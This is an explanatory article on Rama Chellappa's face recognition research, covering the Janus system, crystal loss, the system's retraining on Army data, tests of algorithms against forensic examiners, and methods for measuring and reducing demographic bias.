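# Rama Chellappa on face recognition: accuracy, demographic bias and responsible use

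## The Janus face recognition system and its transfer to the US Army

Face recognition software identifies people from images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, and police forces use it to search photographs. Rama Chellappa, an electrical engineer, took his doctorate at Purdue University in 1981 and taught at the University of Southern California for ten years. He then spent 29 years at the University of Maryland before moving to Johns Hopkins University in 2020. Biometric Update's *AI computer vision and facial recognition pioneer and Nuggets COO each honored* covers the move. He co-wrote surveys of face recognition with Wilson and Sirohey in 1995 and with Zhao, Phillips and Rosenfeld in 2003.

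From 2014, Chellappa's Maryland group built a face recognition system for Janus, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies. A company took over the software, and the US Army retrained it on military photographs. Chellappa's group later found that the system was biased by skin tone and gender.

### How software compares faces

Verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification means searching a collection of known faces for the person in an image, as a detective does with a still from a security camera. The image is called the probe, and the collection is called the gallery.

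In both tasks, a neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) turns each face into a face descriptor, a list of numbers that is often a few hundred long. Two photographs of the same person should give similar descriptors. The software scores the similarity of two descriptors and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

A face recognition system can go wrong by matching two different people or by missing a match between two images of one person. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it accepts. For example, a system might compare 1,000 same-person pairs and a million different-person pairs. If it accepts 950 of the same-person pairs and 1,000 of the different-person pairs with the threshold at 0.5, its true match rate is 95% and its false match rate is 0.1%.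 Raising the threshold to 0.7 might reduce the accepted pairs to 800 and 10, which would lower the true match rate to 80% and the false match rate to 0.001%.

An accuracy figure therefore means little without its false match rate. A rate that suits a passport gate can be useless for a search. At 0.1%, a search through a gallery of a million other people returns about a thousand wrong candidates, so the papers below report results at one in a million and even one in ten million.

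### What the intelligence agencies wanted

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Analysts had more photographs and video than they could look through, and face recognition software at the time worked best on posed, frontal identity photographs. It lost accuracy when the light was poor, the resolution was low, the head was turned or the face was partly hidden, according to *Accelerating Image Recognition Using High Performance Computing* (2023), a paper by Chellappa and eleven co-authors on the Janus system's later transfer to the Army.

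According to IARPA's *Janus* page, the program aimed to dramatically improve face recognition on such material despite changes in age, pose, illumination and expression. The new systems were to combine every available still and video of a person instead of picking the single best frame. IARPA chose four prime contractors: SRI International, Systems & Technology Research, the University of Southern California and the University of Maryland.

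The programme also needed a harder test. Researchers had been measuring progress on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of web photographs, where the best software by then reached a true match rate of roughly 99% at a false match rate of 1%. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, Klare, Klein and colleagues pointed out that the makers of such collections had gathered the faces with a standard face detector that finds only nearly frontal faces, so the tests excluded any face the detector missed.

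Their 2015 replacement, IARPA Janus Benchmark A (IJB-A), holds 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of 500 people, chosen for a wide geographic spread. Crowd workers marked the faces by hand, so the set includes profiles and partly hidden faces. The different-person pairs are also harder to tell apart than random ones, because both people have the same gender and a similar skin colour. The team's baseline, a government system, had a true match rate of 40.6% at a false match rate of 1%, and 19.8% at 0.1%.

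### The Maryland system, step by step

*A Fast and Accurate System for Face Detection, Identification, and Verification* (Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) describes the system as it stood near the end of the programme. Chellappa is the last of its ten authors.

First, a detection network scans the image in a single pass, which takes about a tenth of a second, and draws a box around each face. The group designed it to find small faces and puts the lower size limit at about eight pixels.

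A second network then finds landmarks such as the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software rotates and scales each face until these points are in standard positions. This corrects for head tilt and differences in face size. It can't correct for a head turned away from the camera, so the descriptor has to handle that.

Two further networks produce the descriptors. The group trained both to name the person in a picture, using about 5.6 million images of some 58,000 people. The system uses the layer just before the answer rather than the name itself. This layer gives 512 numbers that the network has learned to use for telling people apart, and a further trained step reduces them to 128. Where there are several images of a person, the system averages the descriptors within each video and then across all the videos and photographs, so a clip of hundreds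 of frames counts no more than one photograph.

The system compares two descriptors by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Each of the two networks produces a score, and the system compares the average with the threshold.

### Crystal loss

The group's main addition was to the training of the descriptor networks. Training works by driving down a "loss", a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition*, took the usual choice, called softmax loss, and put one condition on it:

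$$s_{i,k}=w_k\cdot f_i+b_k,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(s_{i,k})}$$

$$\text{minimise}\quad -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert f_i\rVert=\alpha$$

Here *M* is the number of images in a training batch, *fᵢ* is the descriptor of image *i*, *yᵢ* is the person in that image, and *C* is the number of people in the training set. The final layer gives each descriptor a score *s* against every person *k*, using that person's weights *wₖ* and offset *bₖ*. The fraction *pᵢ* is the probability the network gives to the right person. This is ordinary softmax loss with a new condition, shown on the right, that forces every descriptor to have the same length, α.

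Without the condition, once a network classifies an easy face correctly, it can lower its loss further just by making the descriptor longer, which raises the probability it gives the correct identity. Hard faces gain nothing from this, and training tends to neglect them. The group checked this by sorting the IJB-A material by descriptor length. Long descriptors came from sharp frontal faces and short ones from blurred or sharply turned faces, and accuracy was very poor on pairs in which both descriptors were short.

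The extra length also does not help recognition, since the final comparison uses only the angle between descriptors. With the length fixed, the network can lower its loss only by reducing the angle between descriptors of the same person and increasing it between those of different people. Fixing the length also gives blurred profile images the same weight in training as studio portraits.

The value of α matters. If all descriptors lie on a small sphere, the network can't become confident about anyone, because there is too little room to separate so many people. Assuming that the directions for any two people are at least 90 degrees apart, the group derived a lower bound for reaching an average probability *p*:

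$$\alpha_{low}=\log\frac{p\,(C-2)}{1-p}$$

For a training set of 13,403 people and a probability of 0.9, the formula gives a bound of about 11.7, and results were poor at 8 and steady from 16 upwards. But the formula is a rule of thumb, because its assumption holds only for fewer than 1,024 people in this case, twice the count of numbers in a descriptor, and both of the group's training sets were far larger. With 58,207 people the bound is about 13, but good results needed a value above 30, and the group conceded that the bound was not of much use there.

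The gain from crystal loss is clear because the comparison used the same network and training images for both losses. On IJB-A, at a false match rate of 0.01%, the true match rate rose from 55.3% with softmax loss to 74.4% with crystal loss. With a training set about seven times as large, it rose from 73.0% to 83.2%, so more data reduced the gain from crystal loss but did not eliminate it.

Crystal loss cannot restore detail missing from a bad image, so two blurred faces of different people can still get a high score. When almost no false matches are allowed, a few such pairs can greatly reduce accuracy. Ranjan and colleagues therefore added a correction that lowers the score when the face detector was unsure about both faces. On IJB-C, a larger successor to IJB-A, this raised the true match rate from 66.6% to 71.4% at a false match rate of one in ten million.

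### Results from 2015 to 2018

The group's scores on IJB-A rose steeply. At a false match rate of 1%, its 2015 system reached 77.6%, compared with 40.6% for the government baseline, but it needed a hand-marked face in each video. Chellappa, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Design of an End-to-End Automated System*, then removed the manual step. Their fully automatic version scored 83.1% when they left out comparisons in which it had found no face, and 78.1% when they counted those as failures, so the detector's misses lowered the score by five points. By 2018 the group had reached 96.9%. Crystal loss accounts for only part of the rise, since the group had also moved to deeper networks and more than ten times as many training images.

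IJB-C has 3,531 people and more than 15 million different-person pairs, which is enough to measure much lower false match rates. The table gives true match rates from the crystal loss paper. VGGFace is an earlier network from Oxford that researchers often used for comparison.

| False match rate | Government baseline | VGGFace | Maryland network, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.0% | 87.1% | 97.7% |
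| 0.1% | 33.0% | 74.8% | 95.6% |
| 0.01% | 14.7% | 59.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.001% | 6.6% | 43.7% | 87.4% |
| One in a million | 3.0% | 32.2% | 81.2% |
| One in ten million | not given | not given | 71.4% |

Two other Janus teams, unnamed in the paper, scored 62.9% and 50.0% at the one-in-a-million setting. The paper shows the 15 worst false matches at that setting. Most involve people who are not white, which the group attributed to training data dominated by white faces.

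Chellappa was more upbeat in public. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Tackle Facial Verification Software Head On*, from April 2018, he put the software's accuracy at "greater than ninety percent" with false alarms as low as one in a million. The software did not reach that accuracy on IJB-C, but it did on Challenge Set 5, another Janus test, which consists only of still photographs. Ranjan and colleagues report 95.8% on that test at a false alarm rate of one in a million. So the same software could miss one match in 25 or one in five, depending on the pictures.

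Two years earlier, in 2016, Chellappa and colleagues had been cautious, writing that the deep networks of the day were "more like the Model-T cars", a working technology at an early stage. They wanted networks that needed less training data and coped better with blur, low resolution and faces turned from the camera, along with some theory of why the networks worked. They also wanted a systematic way to adapt a network to images unlike those it had learned from, a problem the Army ran into.

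### Retraining on military photographs

Maryland delivered its final version of the software to IARPA in the spring of 2020. MUKH Technologies, a company spun off from the university to sell the Janus software, developed it further under an exclusive licence. In May 2022 the Army Research Laboratory received an improved version called 3C-prime. According to *Accelerating Image Recognition Using High Performance Computing*, the laboratory wanted to know whether its supercomputers could speed up training and handle more people and images, and whether the extra data would make the system more accurate.

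The Defense Department supplied 24.3 million images of 7.8 million people, with names removed and demographic details kept. The existing software could train on only about 300,000 people, because its final layer has a separate output for each person and a larger layer didn't fit in the graphics processors' memory. The team spread this layer over several machines and had each training step compare a face with only a sample of the other people. This cut the time to train on 300,000 people from around three weeks to less than two days. The largest run covered 2.3 million people and 17 million images. The team trained 45 models in all, some on subsets chosen to balance the demographics.

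For the main test, the team held back photographs of 197,581 people who did not appear in the training data. At a false match rate of one in ten million, 3C-prime had a true match rate of 90%, and the best retrained models reached 99%. Across the test's 98,802 same-person pairs, that is a drop from about 9,900 missed matches to about 1,000. In identification, 3C-prime ranked the right person first for about 96% of probes, and the best new models did so for more than 99%.

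These gains are large, but the test is barely big enough to measure a false-match rate of one in ten million. It contained 19.8 million different-person pairs, so about two false matches set the threshold. The team had found labelling errors in the data, and a single mislabelled pair could shift the threshold. Identification results do not depend on the threshold and also improved, so the improvement is real even if the exact size of the verification gain is uncertain.

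On IJB-C, by contrast, the retrained models were somewhat worse than 3C-prime overall, although they performed well at false match rates below 0.001%, which the team considers realistic for actual use. Accuracy on IJB-C improved as the training set grew from 300,000 to one million people, but hardly improved between one million and 2.3 million.

The team attributes the result to the military photographs being too much alike. They resemble driving licence pictures, with little expression and controlled lighting, and mostly show men from a limited geographic region. 3C-prime was trained on more varied pictures. The team expected the new models to match or outperform 3C-prime if they were trained on more varied data, but did not run that experiment. It based its description of the photographs on looking through a selection of them. The paper also does not separate the effect of expression from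 that of demographics, although the remedies would differ.

I would not be surprised if both mattered.

The retrained models are the better choice for an agency that compares one identity photograph with another, but the IJB-C results suggest that the older model is better for news pictures or amateur video at most settings. The 99% figure is an average over a test set from the same mostly male collection, so it is a poor measure of how well the models recognise women.

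### Recognition from hundreds of metres

IARPA has since turned to recognising people at greater distances. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), its Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) programme aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through air turbulence, or from watchtowers and drones. Chellappa had worked towards this before Janus. In 2008 his team won a Defense Department grant of $1.5 million a year to recognise people at sea by face, gait and voice, according to the University of Maryland's *Researchers Win MURI Award for Maritime Biometrics*.

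At such distances the face may be just a blur, and his recent work focuses on the whole body. BRIAR supported his part in *Cross-Spectral Body Recognition with Side Information Embedding* (2025), which addresses matching people between infrared and visible-light images and how distance hides parts of the body. *AttriBE* (2026), which he also co-wrote, measures how strongly body descriptors encode a person's attributes.

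IJB-C is still used as a demanding test. *TransFIRA+* (2026) pairs it with BRIAR for that reason and treats Labeled Faces in the Wild as too easy to show differences between methods. BRIAR is much harder than IJB-C. In *Restore What Matters*, a study from three other universities, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a true match rate of 62.6% on BRIAR video at a false match rate of 0.1%. The Maryland network had reached 95.6% on IJB-C at the same false match rate eight years earlier. Cleaning up the video before recognition raised the true match rate on BRIAR by less than one percentage point, and training the clean-up and recognition together brought it to 64.1%.

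## The 2018 test of algorithms against forensic examiners

The Janus benchmarks compared programs with one another but not with forensic examiners, the trained professionals who match faces for investigations and testify about their findings in court. Researchers knew little about how accurate the examiners were, although a 2009 report by the US National Research Council had stressed the need to measure this.

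In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested examiners and algorithms on the same pictures. P. Jonathon Phillips works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Chellappa is one of his 14 co-authors. The best algorithm, which came from Chellappa's group, scored slightly above the median examiner. Combining one examiner's judgments with that algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' judgments.

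### Participants, pictures and algorithms

The 184 participants came from five groups. The 57 examiners make slow, detailed comparisons that can be used as evidence in court. The 30 reviewers also have training, but work faster and mostly produce leads for investigators. The 13 super-recognizers have an unusual natural ability with faces and no forensic training. For comparison, the team added 53 fingerprint examiners, who know forensic work but not face comparison, and 31 students, who represented the general public.

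Everyone compared the same 20 pairs of faces, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from +3 (the observations strongly support that they are the same person) to −3 (the observations strongly support that they are not). The students finished in one session. The others had three months, and the examiners and reviewers used their own laboratories' tools and methods. An earlier test had given examiners only 30 seconds per pair, so this one was much closer to real casework.

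The team deliberately chose hard pairs. It started from 9,307 roughly frontal photographs of 507 people, taken at the University of Notre Dame in varied indoor and outdoor light. It kept pairs that leading algorithms from 2006 or good student participants had misjudged, then sorted these by difficulty using examiners' results on the 30-second test. Eight of the final 20 pairs came from a pool that the 2006 algorithms had misjudged every time. This screening may have helped the newer algorithms, because it selected pairs for their difficulty to people but not for their difficulty to deep networks.

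Four algorithms scored the pairs. A2015 was VGGFace, the Oxford network that also appears in the IJB-C results. Chellappa's group built A2016, A2017a and A2017b, and trained A2017b with descriptors of fixed length, the idea behind crystal loss. The team checked that none of the four had been trained on the Notre Dame photographs.

### How the groups and algorithms scored

The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the share of all combinations of one same-person pair and one different-person pair in which the judge rates the same-person pair higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1.0, and guessing would give 0.5. Because the AUC needs no threshold, it doesn't penalize a cautious judge who rarely gives a rating above +1.

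| Group or algorithm | AUC (median for groups) |
|---|---|
| A2017b | 0.96 |
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| A2017a | 0.85 |
| Super-recognizers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| A2016 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| A2015 | 0.68 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to that of a typical examiner. The differences between examiners, reviewers and super-recognizers were not statistically significant.

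Scores varied widely within each group. Every specialist group included someone who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. A2017b outscored 73% of the face specialists, but 35% of the examiners outscored A2017b. Carlos Castillo, a co-author from Maryland, compared the result with the chess computer Deep Blue's matches against Garry Kasparov, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Study Validates Face Recognition Experts*. The comparison overstates the result, because Deep Blue beat the world champion, whereas A2017b did not beat the best examiners.

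The examiners were also rarely wrong when they were sure. They gave the top rating of +3 in 0.9% of their judgements of different-person pairs, or about four of 456. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* and found that the examiners most often chose +2 and −2, while the super-recognizers mostly chose +3 and −3. Agreement between examiners was only fair, though, with pairs averaging 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

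### Combining an examiner with an algorithm

Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner check a comparison. The 2018 team modelled this by averaging the ratings of people who had worked independently, a method called fusion. To include an algorithm, the team rescaled its similarity scores to the range of the human ratings. If an examiner rates a pair of images 2 and the algorithm's rescaled score is 2.42, the fused rating is their average, 2.21.

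Averaging helps most when the two judges make different mistakes. In this invented example, an examiner and an algorithm each rate four pairs:

| Pair | Truth | Examiner | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same person | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| B | Same person | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| C | Different people | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| D | Different people | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

The examiner wrongly puts B below D, and the algorithm wrongly puts A below C. Each ranks three of the four combinations correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. When their scores are averaged, both same-person pairs rank above both different-person pairs, so the AUC is 1.0. A second examiner who also put B below D would not have corrected the first one's mistake.

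In the real test, one examiner fused with A2017b had a median AUC of 1.0, so at least half of the 57 examiners ranked every combination correctly once their scores were averaged with the algorithm's. Two examiners together did significantly worse than one examiner with the algorithm. Reaching a median of 1.0 without an algorithm took four examiners.

How much an examiner gained from a partner depended on the partner's quality. Adding A2016 or A2017a helped an examiner about as much as adding a second examiner, while adding A2015 didn't help. Adding A2017a to an examiner who already had A2017b didn't help either. Even the combined judgments of ten students scored only 0.88, less than the median examiner working alone.

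### Limits of the test

Phillips says in *Biometrics Human Examiner Overview*, a set of NIST slides, that the examiners had time for only 20 pairs. With 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs, there are only 96 combinations to rank. A2017b got about 92 of them right and the median examiner about 89. Rating a single different-person pair too high can make up to 12 combinations wrong, so the algorithm's lead over the median examiner is too small to mean much. The improvement from A2015 to A2017b is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

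Eight different-person pairs are also too few to measure a false match rate as low as one in a million, the kind of rate that matters in a search. The test covered only verification. Searching a large gallery is harder because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the probe. The pictures came from a six-megapixel camera rather than a security camera. The test didn't reproduce a police workflow, in which an officer may see the software's answer before giving an opinion.

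Phillips and his co-authors do not break the results down by the race of the people pictured, and only call for future tests on faces from "diverse demographic categories". Phillips's slides describe one such follow-up, which gave 14 examiners of Caucasian ancestry and 48 Caucasian students up to 30 seconds for each pair. The examiners beat the students on Caucasian faces but not significantly on East Asian ones. With so few examiners, the test could easily have missed a real advantage on East Asian faces, and the examiners had none of their usual tools. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that the 0.93 holds for every group.

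Yates and Phillips (2023), in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, ran a similar test using pairs of Black and white faces that were hard both for people and for a 2019 algorithm. Two leading systems made no errors, while the 105 human participants did better than chance but far from perfectly. The images were all frontal, and the perfect scores don't rule out differences between groups on harder images.

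The Maryland researchers had a stake in the 2018 result. The paper discloses that the university was applying for a patent on parts of A2017a and A2017b, with Chellappa as a co-inventor, and that the Maryland team ran the algorithms itself. Phillips and Alice O'Toole, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Dallas, wrote the paper, and none of the Maryland authors helped design the study.

In the university's announcement, Chellappa said, "We don't know yet how this finding should be implemented in forensic practices," though he thought forensic science could use the software as a tool. He described the study as a step towards learning how people and machines can best work together.

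### Later tests of people and algorithms together

A mostly different team, which included David White from the 2018 study, later got similar results on other pictures. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) used a 20-pair proficiency test that European forensic institutes had set in 2018. Examiners averaged 91.0%, super-recognizers 88.0% and ten open-source networks 87.6%, with no significant difference between them. Novices averaged 76.2%. Forensic laboratories that submitted a joint answer reached 97.4%.

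Fusing human experts with networks gave scores of 92% to 99% and almost always beat fusing people with people or networks with networks. The main analysis used the networks that had done best on the same test, which inflates the result, but Towler and colleagues report that nearly all the networks gave similar results.

They also found a likely reason for the gain. People and networks roughly agreed about which same-person pairs looked most alike, but their rankings of different-person pairs tended to run in opposite directions. That correlation was weak (−0.19) and based on only seven pairs. It still fits the 2018 result, because if people and networks mistake different pairs of strangers for the same person, averaging their judgments will cancel many of the mistakes.

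NIST has since studied how specialists reach their answers. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) showed 27 specialists two faces in full and a third that was completely covered. The specialists uncovered the third face one feature at a time to decide which of the two people it showed. They were often right after seeing one or two features. They strongly preferred to uncover ears, but their choice of feature changed depending on how similar the two visible faces were.

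Professional guidelines call for examiners to compare the whole face, so it is striking that the specialists needed so little of it. But they lost points for each feature after the first, which gave them a reason to stop early. One of the two faces was also always the right answer, which is not guaranteed in a real case. If specialists also rely on a few telling details in casework, that might help explain why their mistakes differ from a network's. The experiment did not include networks, so this is a guess.

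Fusion can also reduce accuracy. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2018 data and found that the benefit shrinks as the gap in accuracy between the partners grows. When they fused A2017b with each of the 184 participants, the median AUC was 0.969, slightly above the algorithm's 0.958, but the weakest participants pulled the mean down to 0.944. The mean rose to 0.975 when they fused the algorithm only with people who scored at least 0.77 alone and used the algorithm's answer for the rest. The median examiner, reviewer and super-recognizer all meet that threshold, but the median fingerprint examiner and student do not.

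The team chose this cut-off and measured the gain on the same people and pictures, so the improvement is probably somewhat smaller in practice. In a second test, with 84 pairs and an older network, the best cut-off allowed only half as large a gap. A laboratory would need to test its own staff and software before deciding whose ratings to average.

All of these results depend on the person and the algorithm judging separately. In everyday use, a person more often reviews a match that the software has already declared. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people leaned towards the algorithm's answer, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an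 experiment in which participants followed the software's labels even after the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) discusses one remedy, which is to show the algorithm's answer only after the person has made a first decision. That would preserve some of the independence of the 2018 test.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch false matches. 801 untrained volunteers judged pairs of faces that one of four commercial algorithms had scored highly, without being told the algorithm's verdict. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings (false match rates between 0.1% and 0.01%) and 21% of those from the strictest (between 0.001% and 0.0001%). Strangers who get past a strict threshold look more alike,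 so people also find them harder to tell apart.

A strict threshold still protects better against false matches. In the strictest range, the algorithm lets through about one-hundredth as many pairs of strangers as in the loosest, while reviewers miss a share of them only about two and a half times as large. The choice of algorithm also matters, since reviewers missed nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others of similar accuracy. The volunteers also did not accept a third of the genuine matches. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better, and expect anyone to do worse with poorer pictures.

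## Measuring and reducing bias in the group's own system

The accuracy figures for the Maryland system are averages, so they can hide lower accuracy for some groups. In 2021 Chellappa's group reported that its own network was less accurate for women than for men. On IJB-C, at a false match rate of 0.1%, the network recognised 95.2% of same-person pairs of men and 92.4% of same-person pairs of women.

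The methods in two papers from that year closed most of the gap, largely by making the network worse at recognising men. The papers' measure of bias can also miss differences in false match rates, which vary more between groups than other error rates do in current government tests.

### Gender and skin tone in the descriptors

The group had trained its networks only to tell people apart, without labels for gender or skin tone. In *PASS*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) checked whether the networks' descriptors contained this information anyway. They trained a small classifier to predict gender from the descriptors of 60,000 IJB-C images, half of which showed men, and tested it on 20,000 images of other people.

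The classifier was right 86.7% of the time on descriptors from Crystalface, the group's network trained with crystal loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar classifier chose correctly between light, medium and dark skin 89.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

This is a privacy problem, because someone who stole a database of descriptors could work out the gender and skin tone of the people in it. The link to bias is less certain. The group compared Crystalface with ArcFace, a widely used network from other researchers. ArcFace descriptors revealed less about gender (82.1%), and ArcFace had smaller gaps between groups at most settings. But comparing two networks is weak evidence that revealing less about gender causes the smaller gaps, especially since the two were trained on different data.

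Dhar and colleagues also found that the last step of the Maryland system, which shortens each descriptor to 128 numbers, made the system more accurate overall but widened the gender gap at every false match rate they tested.

### How the group measured bias

The group defined bias as the gap between two groups' true match rates at the same false match rate:

$$\text{Bias}^{(F)}=\left|\text{TPR}_a^{(F)}-\text{TPR}_b^{(F)}\right|$$

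Here TPR is the true match rate, *a* and *b* are the two groups, and *F* is the false match rate. The true match rates of 95.2% and 92.4% give a bias of 2.8 percentage points.

The group measured bias across three skin tones as the standard deviation of the three true match rates. In *Distill and De-bias* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021), Crystalface had true match rates of 90.6% for both light and medium skin and 86.7% for dark skin at a false match rate of 0.01%, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

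Some earlier work had compared groups by AUC, the measure used in the 2018 test of examiners. The group rejected it because it is a poor guide to accuracy at the strict thresholds real systems use. For example, in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested A2017b, the Maryland algorithm that had scored slightly above the median examiner, on Caucasian and East Asian faces. A2017b recognised Caucasian faces more accurately at false match rates below 0.1%, even though its AUC was nearly the same for both groups (0.9997 for Caucasian faces and 0.9992 for East Asian ones).

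The bias also depended on the difficulty of the pictures. A2017b showed almost no bias on the two easier sets of photographs, but a clear advantage for Caucasian faces on the hardest set. A test on easy pictures can therefore miss a bias that would appear on harder ones.

### PASS

PASS stands for Protected Attribute Suppression System. It leaves the finished recognition network alone and adds a small network that turns each 512-number descriptor into a new one of 256 numbers. The aim is to keep the person's identity in the new descriptor while removing gender or skin tone. Training for gender goes as follows:

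1. Train the small network, together with an identity classifier, to name the person in each image.
2. Freeze the small network and train several gender classifiers on its descriptors.
3. Freeze the gender classifiers and adjust the small network, so that the identity classifier still works but the gender classifiers become uncertain.
4. Retrain one of the gender classifiers on the changed descriptors, and return to step 3.

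In step 3, training minimises this loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\max_k\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\log o_{k,i}\right)$$

The first term penalises errors in naming the person. In the second, *o* is the probability that gender classifier *k* assigns to category *i*, and *N* is the number of categories. This term is lowest when a classifier gives every category the same probability. With two genders, it is 0.69 for a 50/50 split and 1.20 for 90/10. Only the classifier furthest from an even split counts, because the term takes the maximum over all classifiers. The weight λ sets how much accuracy can be lost to reduce bias, and raising it generally lowered both bias and the true match rate.

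Retraining only one gender classifier per round was essential. If all the classifiers are retrained at once, the small network can move the gender information to another part of the descriptor, then move it back after they have adjusted. If only one is retrained, the others can still detect the information in its old place. On Crystalface, gender could still be predicted correctly 86.4% of the time after retraining all the classifiers at once, compared with 86.7% originally. Retraining one at a time reduced this to 80.5%, still far above chance.

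For gender, the group trained PASS on images of 39,712 men and 18,308 women. For skin tone, the group used race as a substitute because it knew of no large collection with skin tone labels. The images labelled by race came from BUPT-BalancedFace, a set of 1.3 million pictures of 28,000 people labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian.

PASS takes little computation because the small network and its classifiers have about 300,000 adjustable weights or fewer, compared with 11 million in some rival methods that retrain a whole network. An agency could also convert its stored descriptors without needing the original photographs.

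### Distill and De-bias

For the second method, Dhar and colleagues first made heat maps showing which parts of frontal faces affect a network's output, then averaged the maps by group. For ArcFace, the average maps for men and women had a similarity of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same pattern, and those for light and dark skin had a similarity of 0.28. They suspected that this difference contributed to bias, and tried to make the network process both groups in the same way.

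It used knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). For gender, the method has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on images of men, the group that existing networks recognise better.
2. Copy the teacher to make a student, and train the student on images of women while keeping its descriptors close to those the teacher gives for the same images.
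3. Copy that student and train the copy on everyone, keeping its descriptors close to those of the step 2 network.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same form of loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\left(1-\frac{f_s\cdot f_t}{\lVert f_s\rVert\,\lVert f_t\rVert}\right)$$

The first term again penalises errors in naming the person. The second is 1 minus the cosine between the student's descriptor *fₛ* and the descriptor *fₜ* of the teacher, which stays frozen throughout.

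The group called the result of step 2 D&D and the result of step 3 D&D++. Step 3 recovers some accuracy because neither earlier network was trained on the whole dataset. On Crystalface, at a false match rate of 0.01%, the overall true match rate fell from 91.2% to 80.5% after step 2 and rose to 84.4% after step 3.

All training used BUPT-BalancedFace. For skin tone, the group counted Caucasian and Asian faces as light and African and Indian faces as dark, and started with the light group. These categories are crude, though the test on IJB-C used that benchmark's own skin tone labels.

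### Accuracy lost for the bias removed

The table gives results for Crystalface on IJB-C. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last two columns give the overall true match rate. The starting points differ slightly because the two papers trained Crystalface on different images.

| Method | Groups compared | False match rate | Gap before | Gap after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
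| PASS | Men, women | 0.01% | 4.6 | 0.3 | 91.0% | 83.9% |
| PASS | Men, women | 0.1% | 2.8 | 0.0 | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| PASS | Light, dark skin | 0.1% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| D&D++ | Men, women | 0.01% | 4.9 | 1.1 | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| D&D++ | Men, women | 0.1% | 3.1 | 0.2 | 95.0% | 91.4% |
| D&D++ | Light, dark skin | 0.01% | 3.8 | 1.3 | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| D&D++ | Light, dark skin | 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 95.0% | 93.4% |

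The gaps narrowed because the true match rate fell more for the better-recognised group than for the other group. With PASS at 0.1%, it fell from 95.2% to 90.9% for men and from 92.4% to 90.9% for women. With D&D++ at 0.01%, it fell from 92.0% to 84.1% for men and from 87.1% to 83.0% for women. After either remedy, a passport gate would be less likely to recognise a woman. D&D++ for skin tone did the least harm, lowering the true match rate for people with dark skin by half a percentage point at 0.01%.

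The group scored the trade-off as the percentage cut in bias minus the percentage cut in the true match rate. D&D++ for gender at 0.1% removed 94% of the bias and 4% of the true match rate, for a score of 0.90. The loss looks larger when counted as missed matches, which rose from 5.0% to 8.6% of same-person pairs, an increase of more than 70%.

PASS was also less reliable on ArcFace. The figures in the *PASS* paper imply that the gender gap fell from 2.1 points to 1.9 at a false match rate of 0.001%, and from 1.3 to 1.0 at 0.1%, but rose from 1.5 to 2.3 at 0.01%. When the group reran PASS for the second paper, with a smaller ArcFace network and different training images, the gap at 0.001% rose from 4.2 points to 8.7. Men's true match rate fell by 20 points and women's by seven, so women now had the higher rate. D&D++ cut the original 4.2-point gap to 0.2, but the overall true match rate fell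 from 87.9% to 82.5%.

D&D++ therefore looks like the better method, but the rerun kept PASS's original settings, which may not have suited the new network. Because IJB-C has too few pairs of dark-skinned people to go lower, the tables in both papers also stop at 0.001% for gender and 0.01% for skin tone, which is looser than a large search needs.

### One threshold or two

A more basic limitation of the group's measure is that it uses separate thresholds for men and women. To compare them at a false match rate of 0.01%, it finds one threshold that gives that rate for pairs of men and another that gives it for pairs of women. The supplement to *Distill and De-bias* says that equal error rates require "two appropriate thresholds", one for each group.

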